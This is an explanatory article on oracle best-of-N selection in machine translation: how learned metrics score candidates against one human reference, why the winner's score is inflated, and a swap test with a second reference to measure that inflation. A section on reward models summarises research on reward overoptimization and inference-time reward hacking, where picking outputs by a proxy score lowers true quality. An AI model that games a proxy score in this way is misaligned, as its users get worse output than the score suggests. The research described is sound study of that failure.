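# Choosing the best of N outputs against one reference: how the score is inflated and how to measure it

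## What oracle selection is and how it is done

In oracle selection, a system produces N outputs for the same input, and a program picks the one that best matches a correct output written by a human. This can be done only on test data, because in real use nobody has the human answer (anyone who did would not need the system). The method is called "oracle" selection because it relies on this unavailable information. Speech recognition researchers also use it, but most of the evidence comes from machine translation, because translation has test sets in which several people translated the same sentences independently.

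### One sentence, many good translations

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) includes a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", roughly "as announced". One human translator wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably", another that it happened "on cue". Both translations are correct, but they share almost no words after "The outbreak". Most test sets have only one such translation per sentence, which serves as the reference. A reference is a human-written output for the same input, and a program compares the candidates against it. It is only one of the many translations that competent people could have written.

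The older way to make the comparison is to count shared words. BLEU, the best-known metric of this kind, calculates what proportion of the candidate's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It combines the four proportions by a geometric mean and lowers the result if the output is too short. A faithful translation that uses different words therefore scores badly. Freitag and colleagues had two human translations of an English–German news test set. One scored 31.5 BLEU against the other, while ordinary machine output scored 34.3 against the same reference. Professional translators who marked the errors in both ranked them the other way round, giving the human translation 0.39 penalty points per sentence and the machine output 2.03.

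A learned metric is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict the rating a person would give. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) built one, *BLEURT*, from BERT, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They made about 6.5 million altered copies of 1.8 million Wikipedia segments by filling gaps with other words, translating into another language and back, or dropping words. They trained the network to predict several automatic signals, including BLEU, for each pair of original and altered copy, and then trained it on human ratings of real translations. BLEURT takes the reference and the candidate as input and returns one number. On ratings from the 2017 round of WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, its scores had an average correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings, against 0.48 for BLEU computed sentence by sentence. In the comparison by Freitag and colleagues,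 a later version of BLEURT scored the human translation higher than the machine output, 75.6 to 71.6, as the professionals had.

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) takes the source sentence as a third input. It passes source, candidate and reference separately through a multilingual language model, which turns each into a vector. It then computes products and differences between the candidate's vector and the other two, and feeds these into a small network trained to match human judgements. The newest metrics follow the same outline with larger models. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built theirs on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and trained a single version that can score with or without a reference. Their sample input shows how small the differences between a translation and its reference can be, with "draft" in the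 translation and "draught" in the British reference.

Even with better training, the score still depends on the reference. BLEURT doesn't use the source, so it can't correct for anything the reference translator left out or translated loosely. COMET does use the source, but Rei and colleagues found that adding the source's own vector to the final step barely helped. They left it out on the intuition that the reference carries the most important information.

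### The procedure

1. Sample N candidates for each input from the system. These are the candidate pool.
2. Score every candidate against the reference with the learned metric.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest score.
4. Average the winners' scores over the test set.

Write $H_i$ for the candidate pool of input $i$, $r_i$ for its reference, $u$ for the metric and $n$ for the number of inputs. Then

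$$h_i^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H_i} u(h, r_i), \qquad \text{oracle score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(h_i^{*}, r_i).$$

(With COMET, $u$ also takes the source, which is the same for every candidate in the pool. With MetricX, whose score predicts the amount of error, the winner is the candidate with the lowest score.)

Freitag and colleagues ran oracle selection with N = 1,000 on 1,002 sentences, which required about a million BLEURT scores. That is a manageable amount of computation, and the rest of their work took more.

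The first step, drawing the candidates, can be done in several ways. Freitag and colleagues sampled straight from the model's probabilities. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, drew 1,024 candidates per sentence but cut off very improbable words at each step. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, drew up to 512 at a raised temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found that selectors choosing from unrestricted samples mostly did worse than beam search, the standard method that looks for the single most probable translation. The same selectors did well when the researchers excluded improbable words from the sampling. An oracle score therefore describes a particular pool, and a reader needs to know N and the sampling method to interpret it. N matters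 because adding candidates to a pool can raise its maximum score but never lower it.

Learned metrics score each sentence separately, and the test-set score is the plain average, so picking the best candidate for each sentence also gives the highest possible average. Standard BLEU instead pools the word counts of the whole test set before computing a score. Researchers who select by BLEU therefore use a smoothed sentence-level version, and the candidates it selects do not necessarily maximise BLEU over the whole set.

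Oracle scores from different software installations may not be comparable, even when they use the same trained metric model. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored one system's English–German translations twice with the same COMET model and got 0.796 with an outdated version of the package and 0.837 with a newer one.

### A worked example

One translator renders the German sentence "Er hat den Termin kurzfristig abgesagt" as "He cancelled the appointment at short notice" (reference A), and another renders it as "He called off the meeting at the last minute" (reference B). Without more context, neither is better. A system produces four candidates, and a learned metric scores each against both references. The sentence and the scores are invented.

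| Candidate | Score against A | Score against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He cancelled the appointment on short notice. | **0.94** | 0.78 |
| 2. He called the meeting off at the last minute. | 0.77 | **0.95** |
| 3. He cancelled the meeting at the last minute. | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 4. He has the date short-term cancelled. | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Candidate 1 scores highest, at 0.94, if the test set contains reference A, and candidate 2 scores highest, at 0.95, if it contains reference B. Either reference rules out candidate 4, which is barely English, so the selection does detect a real difference in quality. But a German speaker would probably have no preference between candidates 1 and 2, and the choice between them depends on whether the translator happened to think of an appointment or a meeting.

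### Selecting without the human answer

A deployed translation system has the same pool of candidates but no reference. Two methods of choosing without one are widely used, and both are easy to confuse with oracle selection because the procedures are so similar.

Quality estimation (QE) reranking doesn't use a reference. A QE model predicts each candidate's quality from the source sentence alone, and the system returns the candidate with the highest prediction. Zouhar and colleagues explain that COMET's developers get a QE version by leaving the reference out of the input. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) calls this method "best-of-N", but the name fits oracle selection equally well, so readers have to check whether the selector behind a best-of-N score had access to the reference.

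Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the reference-based metric and finds something to put in the reference's place, namely the system's own samples. Each candidate gets a score against every sample in a set $P$, and the highest average wins:

$$h_i^{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in H_i} \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{y \in P} u(h, y).$$

The samples in $P$ are called pseudo-references, and they are usually the candidates themselves. In the invented example, suppose the metric gives 0.77 for candidates 1 and 2 compared with each other, 0.84 for 1 and 3, 0.90 for 2 and 3, and 0.40 for any comparison with candidate 4. Excluding self-comparisons, the candidates' averages are 0.67, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.40. Candidate 3 wins because it has something in common with both of the other decent translations, although scoring against either reference would have selected a different candidate.

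If $P$ contains only a single human reference, the average disappears, leaving the formula for oracle selection. mbrs' *Tips*, a documentation page for the software library that Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used, makes this point and explains how to run oracle selection by giving the MBR program a file of true references. In its example, the source is the Japanese for "thank you", the reference is "Thank you", and the five candidates include "Thanks" and "Thank you so much". The candidate that matches the reference exactly should win, though it is hard to call "Thanks" a worse translation.

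MBR decoding and oracle selection share more than software, since both approximate the same ideal objective. Freitag and colleagues describe that objective as a candidate's average score over all the translations that human translators might write, which nobody can compute. MBR decoding approximates it with many translations from the model instead of from humans, while oracle selection uses a single human translation. It isn't obvious in advance which approximation is worse.

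For a pool of 1,000, oracle selection and QE reranking each need 1,000 metric scores per sentence, while MBR decoding in its plain form needs a million. The extra comparisons give MBR decoding some protection against candidates unrelated to the source, since these will resemble few of the other samples. When Freitag and colleagues tried two QE models of the time on their pools, some of the winners had nothing to do with the source sentence. Professional raters gave the two sets of winners 4.05 and 3.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR decoding with BLEURT. The gap has since narrowed. When Chen and colleagues had a large language model judge the output of three recent translation systems, QE reranking came out about level with MBR decoding for two of them.

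### Why anyone runs it

A selector can only return what is in the pool. If its output is poor, either the pool held nothing better and the translation model needs improving, or the selector missed a better output and needs improving itself. Oracle selection seems to show which is the case. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* includes an oracle to assess the "performance ceiling" of the selectors it compares. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) does the same with 64 transcripts per recording, keeping the one with the fewest errors against the true transcript. Its oracle does much better than any real selector, and the paper concludes that the pool contains good enough transcripts and that selectors have room to improve.

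According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all the top systems in recent WMT competitions choose among candidates in one of these ways, either when they translate or when they build training data.

An oracle score seems to show how much a better selector could improve the output. For English–Japanese, *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) reports COMET scores of 65.2 for the baseline output, 69.7 for MBR decoding and 82.7 for the oracle. Taken at face value, these scores mean that MBR decoding achieved 4.5 of a possible 17.5 points, about a quarter, and that a better selector would be well worth building. For English–German, Freitag and colleagues report BLEURT scores of 0.716 for beam search, 0.790 for MBR decoding and 0.827 for the oracle. On the same reading, MBR decoding already achieves two thirds of the possible gain.

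Both calculations treat the oracle's score as a measure of how good the winning translations are. In the invented example, the winner scored 0.94 against reference A, but the same translation would have scored 0.78 against reference B. If real pools behave the same way, a better selector couldn't close some of the gap between MBR decoding and the oracle, because that part doesn't reflect translation quality. To estimate how much room is left for improvement, we first need to know how much of the winner's score does reflect quality.

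## Why the winner's score is too high

In the English–German test by Freitag and colleagues, a second professional translation scored 0.756 BLEURT against the reference, while the oracle's winners averaged 0.827. The winners were picked from machine samples and are unlikely to be better than a professional's translation, so part of their score probably comes from something other than quality. There are two likely sources: the metric may overrate some translations whatever the reference, and a translation may happen to share the reference translator's wording. Picking the highest score favors both along with real quality, and with a few assumptions we can calculate how much each contributes.

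### Three parts of a score

Take one input and its candidate pool, and write candidate $j$'s score against reference A as

$$S_{jA} = \mu_A + Q_j + M_j + F_{jA}.$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the average score in the pool, and the other three terms describe how candidate $j$ differs from that average. $Q_j$ is quality as human judges see it, converted to the metric's scale. $M_j$ is metric error, the part of the score that doesn't reflect quality but stays the same when the reference changes. For example, a metric that overrates long sentences will overrate them against any reference. $F_{jA}$ is the reference-specific part, which comes from agreeing with reference A's particular choices.

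If we scored every candidate against all the translations that competent people might write, candidate $j$'s average score relative to the pool's would be $Q_j + M_j$. $F_{jA}$ is the amount that reference A adds to or takes from that average. Replacing A with another translator's reference B therefore changes only $F_{jA}$. Separating $Q_j$ from $M_j$ requires human judgement, however many references we have.

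In the invented example about the cancelled appointment, candidates 1, 2 and 3 all average 0.86 over the two references. With only two references to go by, the candidates seem to differ only in the reference-specific part of their scores, so candidate 1's win under reference A appears to be luck.

Let $q$, $m$ and $f$ be the variances of the three parts within one input's pool. We use a single pool because differences between inputs don't affect which candidate wins. An easy sentence may raise every candidate's score, but that increase goes into $\mu_A$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about automatic scores in general. A score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly, so the error doesn't change which one is selected.

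### The expected gain

Assume for now that the three parts are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Their sum is then also normal, with variance $q+m+f$, and the winner's score is the largest of $N$ draws from it. Let $k(N)$ be the expected value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The winner's expected lead over a random candidate from the same pool is

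$$\text{same-reference gain} = k(N)\sqrt{q+m+f}.$$

The name means that one reference both selects the winner and evaluates it.

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral behind $k(N)$, which for the largest draw is

$$k(N) = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one draw falls below $x$. The factor $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the chance that all the other draws fall below $x$, and the $N$ in front is there because any of the draws could be the largest. A computer has to evaluate the integral numerically. It comes to about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

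*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a quick estimate, $(0.2069\ln(\ln N)+0.942)^4$, which comes to 1.77, 2.50 and 3.24 for the three larger pools. The better-known formula $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is much too high for small pools (1.67 instead of 1.03 for 4 candidates) and is still too high for 1,000 candidates (3.72 instead of 3.24).

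### How much of the gain is real

The program sees only the total score. How much of a high total should we put down to quality? Under the normal assumptions the answer is simple: on average, each part contributes in proportion to its variance. If a candidate scores $s$ above the pool's average, then

$$E[Q_j \mid s] = \frac{q}{q+m+f}\,s,$$

and likewise for the other parts with $m$ or $f$ on top. If most of the variation in a pool comes from agreement with the reference's wording, a high score is mostly a sign of such agreement.

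The winner is just a candidate with a very high $s$, so the same proportions apply to it. Multiplying the same-reference gain by quality's share gives the real gain:

$$\text{real gain} = k(N)\,\frac{q}{\sqrt{q+m+f}}.$$

Now suppose reference A selects the winner and reference B evaluates it. The winner's quality and metric error carry over. Its agreement with A's wording no longer counts, and its agreement with B's wording played no part in the selection, so that averages zero. The lead that is left is the cross-reference gain:

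$$\text{cross-reference gain} = k(N)\,\frac{q+m}{\sqrt{q+m+f}}.$$

Dividing this by the same-reference gain gives the transfer ratio:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{q+m}{q+m+f}, \qquad \text{real share} = \frac{q}{q+m+f}.$$

The transfer ratio is never smaller than the real share, because changing the reference removes the reference-specific part but not the metric error. If the metric overrates a winner under both references, the winner can keep its whole lead under the second and still be no better than the average candidate.

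We can't observe $q$, $m$ and $f$ directly, but we can calculate the transfer ratio if we have two references. Within one pool, the scores under A and B share only $Q$ and $M$, so their covariance is $q+m$. If the two sets of scores have the same variance, dividing the covariance by that variance gives their correlation, which is the transfer ratio.

The variances needn't be equal. One translator may have worked literally and the other freely, for example. A standard result on ranked pairs, which Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, restates and credits to David and Galambos, covers this case. Draw $N$ pairs from a two-variable normal distribution and pick the pair with the highest first value. Its second value will exceed the average by $k(N)\,\rho\,\sigma_B$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma_B$ the standard deviation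 of the second values. The first value exceeds its own average by $k(N)\,\sigma_A$. So

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A},$$

which is the slope of the line that best predicts B scores from A scores.

This makes the ratio depend on which reference is used for selection. For example, suppose $q+m$ is 0.006 and the reference-specific variance is 0.004 under A and 0.009 under B. Selecting with A and evaluating with B gives a ratio of 0.60, and swapping the references gives 0.40. The correlation is 0.49 in both cases.

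The correlation or slope has to come from candidates for the same input. Combining scores from a whole test set mixes in the difference between easy and hard sentences, and an easy sentence tends to score well against both references. This can raise the correlation without making selection among the candidates for any one input more reliable.

### An example with numbers

Let $q = 0.004$, $m = 0.002$ and $f = 0.004$. The total variance is 0.010, so the standard deviation of scores within a pool is 0.1. These values are invented, but a spread of that size is plausible for a metric scored from 0 to 1.

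| N | k(N) | Same-reference gain | Cross-reference gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.103 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.177 | 0.106 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.251 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.324 | 0.194 | 0.130 |

A researcher who picked the best of 100 candidates using one reference would report a gain of 0.251. With a second reference, the gain would fall to 0.150. Human judges would find a gain of 0.100 if they could score on the same scale.

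The transfer ratio is 60% and the real share is 40% in every row, because $k(N)$ appears in all three gains and cancels. On these assumptions, a larger pool still produces better winners, but the absolute error also grows, with the reported gain 0.062 too high for 4 candidates and 0.194 too high for 1,000.

A perfect selector, one that saw $Q_j$ itself, would gain $k(N)\sqrt{q}$, or 0.159 with 100 candidates. The oracle's score is far above the quality of the best available translations, and the translations it picks are worse than those, so it isn't a ceiling in the way its name suggests.

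The inflation of the winner's score can therefore be measured in two ways, and *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare several treatments and adopt the best, separates them. Here, the winner's estimate is about 0.15 above the winner's own true value and about 0.09 above the true value of the best option. The first comparison is needed to judge how good the selected translations are, and the second to estimate from the oracle how far selectors could improve.

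### Why an unbiased metric gives a biased winner

The winner's score can be too high even if the metric doesn't score too high in general. In the model, metric error and the reference-specific part both average zero over the pool, so the score of a candidate chosen at random is right on average. But the winner won partly because its errors were positive, and a candidate of the same quality with negative errors would probably have lost.

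Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Their simplest example has three projects, all truly worth zero, with unbiased estimates that each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen project falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The average shortfall is 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten. These are again the values of $k(N)$, because the projects have the same true value and the highest estimate is ahead only because of error.

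The result needs neither normal distributions nor independent errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-line proof. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best, and write $\hat v$ for an estimate and $v$ for a true value. Then

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The first inequality holds because $b$ is truly at least as good as $w$, and the second because $w$ has the highest estimate. The rightmost expression is the error for one fixed option, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. So the winner's error averages zero or more.

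Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. Smith and Winkler spaced the three true values evenly and found that the disappointment fell as the spacing grew, because the truly best option then wins more often. However, their original paper understated the remaining disappointment. Their 2007 correction raises it from 0.22 to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they are two apart. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

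This effect has an older name, regression to the mean. If a teacher picks the pupil with the top mark and sets a second test, that pupil will usually beat the average again, but by less. In the formula animal breeders use, the offspring of selected parents keep only a fraction of their parents' lead, equal to the share of the variation that is heritable. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the breeders' formula, the optimizer's curse and the inflated results of automatic self-improvement are all the same calculation.

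The researchers also tested the normal formula on real data. A language model rewrote its own instructions, four versions at a time, and a program kept the version that did best on a small set of questions. Luck here comes from the choice of questions, as it comes from the choice of reference in translation. In each of nine settings, they split 600 questions into a selection part and a checking part 200 times, using between 8 and 256 questions for selection. Each time, they picked the best rewrite on the selection part and measured its lead on the checking part. The formula predicted the fraction of the lead that was real with an average error of 0.064. With 16 selection questions, that fraction ranged from 1% to 51% across settings.

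That is decent support for the arithmetic, in a task where the errors are averages over many questions and so tend towards a normal distribution. The normal formula systematically overestimated the real fraction when a few rewrites were extremely bad. Using the actual distribution of rewrite quality nearly halved the error, to 0.034. Candidate pools for translation can also contain extremely bad outputs.

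### Duplicates and ceilings

100 sampled translations of a short sentence may include only 16 different ones. Identical translations get the same score with the same error, so a duplicate doesn't add another chance of an inflated score. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good options. An analyst overrates or underrates each option by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the higher estimate is too high on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the chance falls to 50% and the bias disappears.

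For a pool with 16 distinct and roughly equally common translations, the right multiplier is therefore closer to 1.77 than to 2.51. Near-duplicates have a similar but weaker effect. Duplication changes the size of the gain more than the shares, because identical outputs get the same score as each other under any reference.

A translation can't be better than perfect, so its quality $Q_j$ has a maximum, but the formula for the real gain grows without limit as N rises. If the errors are still normally distributed, the measured gain keeps growing after the real gain levels off, so the real share of the measured gain falls.

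Many metrics also have an upper limit on the score itself, or something close to one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) notes that the largest of many bounded values follows a different statistical law from the largest of many normal ones. The largest bounded value approaches the bound but can't exceed it. An easy sentence may have several candidates that score close to the maximum under reference A, so a bigger pool can do little to raise the best score under A. Those same candidates can still have very different scores under reference B.

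The transfer ratio also depends on the metric's scale. Stretching the top of the scale doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the same one wins, but it changes the size of the winner's measured lead. A transfer ratio therefore applies only to the metric and scale used to calculate it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under the normal curve. A candidate with an extremely high score could have good quality and a large error, or mediocre quality and an even larger error. If errors are normally distributed, the second explanation is far less likely, because the probability of an error falls very quickly as its size grows. With heavy tails, a huge error is barely less likely than a slightly smaller one, so a high score is only weak evidence of quality.

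*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of that quality. With normal errors, the winner's expected quality keeps rising towards the limit as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it rises to a plateau below the limit. With heavier tails, it eventually drops back to the pool's average, because selection from a very large pool then depends almost entirely on error.

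How soon this happens depends on how heavy the tails are. The researchers simulated pools of up to 512 candidates with errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees-of-freedom parameter increases. The winner's quality rose and then fell in every simulation with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. At 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution is almost normal, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts an eventual fall there too. Quality that is still rising at the largest pool tested may therefore fall in larger pools.

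Falling back to the average is a limited failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a broad family of tails, best-of-N selection avoids the severe collapse that can occur when a system trains on the same scores.

### When a larger pool gives a worse winner

The winner can also be worse than a random candidate when the errors are largest among the bad candidates. For example, a metric might score competent translations accurately but give most garbled ones low scores and a few very high scores. A competent translation usually wins in a small pool, but a large pool contains so many garbled ones that some will outscore every competent translation.

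Yano and colleagues derive roughly when this happens for tasks with correct and incorrect answers. Let the correct answers' scores have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and the incorrect answers' scores $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about

$$N^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

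The formula is very sensitive to the spread of scores. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 23 candidates if the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, but at about 270,000 if theirs is 1.2. These numbers don't apply directly to translations, which don't divide neatly into correct and incorrect, but small differences in how erratic a metric is could have equally large effects.

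An average measure of accuracy can miss the problem. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the metric ordered pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time, yet selecting by it still failed in this way. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong in one small region with few data. Optimisation chooses a worthless option from that region because the highest predictions are there.

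### What happened with reward models

The best evidence on very large pools comes from reward models, networks trained on human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. Most later work starts from an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements for thousands of winners would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its rankings of answers, used these to pick the best of N answers, and looked at the winners' gold scores.

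Their paper contains the formula for the real share, with quality as one variable and independent noise as the other. The formula implies that the gold score should rise whenever the selecting model's score rises. In the experiments it rose and then fell. The curve fitted

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection moves the output away from ordinary samples, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each reward model. The researchers chose this form from data with up to 1,000 answers per question and then checked that it held up to 60,000.

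For large N, $d$ grows at about the same rate as $k(N)$, so the normal model predicts nearly a straight line. The $\beta$ term is the departure from that line, and it was smaller for larger reward models. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this departure to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

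Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways true quality can change as N grows: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Gui and colleagues explain the shape with a curve that plots average true quality against a candidate's rank in its pool. As N grows, selection uses only the top end of that curve. At N = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. More candidates always help if quality keeps increasing with rank to the very top, but if the curve turns down there, quality will fall once the pool is large enough.

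In recent tests on real answers, such downturns were uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. Three others lowered correctness from two candidates onward. But 32 is a small pool, and these tests don't show what would happen with 1,000 candidates.

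Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the bad combinations almost as well as a measure based on the top scores alone, but it is less useful for predicting how much selection will improve quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of deliberate mislabelling and found that models with similar accuracy could select winners of quite different quality.

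More training data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models, up to 8,192 answers per question, and 600 to 300,000 training comparisons. At the best pool size, the gain in gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The square root of the logarithm increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. If translation metrics behave similarly, collecting more human ratings will reduce metric error but won't come close to removing it.

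One reason to expect oracle selection to be safer than selection by a reward model is that it compares candidates with a competent human translation. A reward model has no reference, so nothing ensures that its highest-scoring outputs are good. The same is true of QE models, whose winners were sometimes unrelated to the source. In oracle selection, a larger pool tends to contain candidates closer to the reference. As long as the metric gives its top scores to near-copies of the reference, the winners' quality shouldn't collapse, however large the pool. A learned metric may not meet this condition, because it may score some odd string above an exact copy.

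A near-copy of reference A scores higher against A than an equally good translation by another person would, so the reference-specific part of the score can keep growing after quality has stopped improving. The transfer ratio would then fall as N increases, contrary to the normal model. Checking whether this happens requires measuring the ratio at several pool sizes.

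## Scoring the winner with a second reference

To measure the transfer ratio, we need a second human translation of every test sentence, so that we can select the winners with one reference and score them with the other.

Researchers who compare language models can check whether a winner was just lucky by scoring it on held-out questions, as Hu and Tang did with their rewritten instructions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two equally good systems, one of which has more variants to choose from. When the same questions are used both to pick the best variant and to score it, the system with more variants scores higher 71% to 88% of the time. Holding out sentences doesn't work in oracle selection, because the program makes a separate choice for every sentence. Each chosen candidate may have won because it happened to match the one reference, so checking it requires another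 reference for the same sentence.

### The swap test

1. From the same pools, pick one set of winners with reference A and another with reference B.
2. Score both sets against A, along with a baseline such as the beam search output.
3. Score the same three outputs against B.

This gives six averages. Write $S_{AB}$ for the score of the A-chosen winners against B, and likewise for the others.

| Output | Scored against A | Scored against B |
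|---|---|---|
| Chosen with A | $S_{AA}$ | $S_{AB}$ |
| Chosen with B | $S_{BA}$ | $S_{BB}$ |
| Baseline | $S_{0A}$ | $S_{0B}$ |

The difference between $S_{AA}$ and $S_{AB}$, along the top row, can reflect more than selection, even though the translations are the same. Suppose B's translator worked more freely than A's, so that every candidate, good or bad, scores 0.05 lower against B. The A-chosen winners would then lose 0.05 from the change of reference alone.

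Such differences between references can be large. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows a machine-translated sentence whose BLEU score ranges from almost 0 to almost 100 depending on the human reference. The best human translation gave the lowest score because its translator restructured the sentence. The COMET scores also varied a lot. In another sentence, some translators left out the verb "collaborate", and the machine translation lost points for including it.

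Score differences between references on single sentences could cancel out over a test set, but some references consistently give higher scores. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), a study of people marking passages of text rather than translating, scored unchanged annotations against different references. The same reference gave the highest score in 13 of 14 cases.

The remedy is to compare down a column, so that one reference evaluates everything. If A is the evaluation reference, then

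$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{S_{BA}-S_{0A}}{S_{AA}-S_{0A}}.$$

A generous reference raises all three scores, and the increase cancels. Holding the evaluation reference fixed also simplifies the ratio. The earlier derivation held the selection reference fixed and gave a ratio of $\rho\,\sigma_B/\sigma_A$. Scored against A, the B-chosen winners lead the pool's average by $k(N)\,\rho\,\sigma_A$ and the A-chosen winners by $k(N)\,\sigma_A$, so the ratio is now $\rho$, the correlation between the two sets of scores within a pool. In the earlier example with unequal references, this version gives 0.49 in both directions, instead of 0.60 in one and 0.40 in the other.

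(This holds if the baseline is a random candidate. A better baseline takes the same amount off both gains, which lowers the ratio.)

The difference $S_{AA}-S_{BA}$ is also worth reporting. This same-reference premium is the number of points the winners gain from being evaluated with the reference that selected them, and it needs no baseline. Its average over the two columns equals the average drop along the two rows, because both averages use the same four numbers. If one reference tends to give higher scores than the other, that difference therefore cancels in the average drop too.

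### An early version with four references

The idea is older than learned metrics. In *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, Och, Gildea and colleagues (2004) wanted to know how much they could improve the output of a pre-neural Chinese–English system by choosing better among its candidates. Their test set had 878 sentences with four English references each. For every sentence they kept a list of up to 16,384 candidates, starting with the system's top-ranked one. Their metric was BLEU, which counts a run of words as correct if it occurs in any of the references.

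They computed two oracles. The "optimal" oracle picks the candidates that give the highest BLEU against all four references. BLEU isn't an average over sentences, so they used a greedy search that might miss the best combination. The "round-robin" oracle picks candidates with one reference and scores them with the other three. It does this once for each of the four references and averages the results.

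To put both oracles on the same scale, the researchers also scored the optimal oracle against three references at a time. This was necessary because the same first-choice translations from the system score 28.3 against three references and 31.6 against four.

| Candidates | Optimal oracle | Round-robin oracle | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3 | 28.3 | – |
| 4 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 32% |
| 16 | 33.2 | 29.9 | 33% |
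| 64 | 35.6 | 30.6 | 32% |
| 256 | 37.8 | 31.3 | 32% |
| 1,024 | 40.0 | 31.7 | 29% |
| 4,096 | 41.8 | 32.0 | 27% |

The ratios are calculated from the published scores. With 1,024 candidates, BLEU rises by 11.7 points if the references used for scoring were also used for selection, and by 3.4 points if they weren't.

The human translations, each scored against the other three, averaged 35.8. The optimal oracle scored more than 4 points higher than that, even though it used a system whose output included "China 14 open border cities achievements remarkable". The round-robin oracle scored about 4 points below the human translators, which is much easier to believe.

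The choice of oracle also affects how we judge a real selector. One of the best features that Och and colleagues later built, a score based on word-by-word translation probabilities, raised BLEU from 31.6 to 32.5 against all four references. The optimal oracle scores 45.3 against the same references, which makes the 0.9-point gain look like 7% of the possible improvement. The gain is about a quarter of the round-robin oracle's 3.4 points, though this comparison is rough because the round-robin gain was measured against three references.

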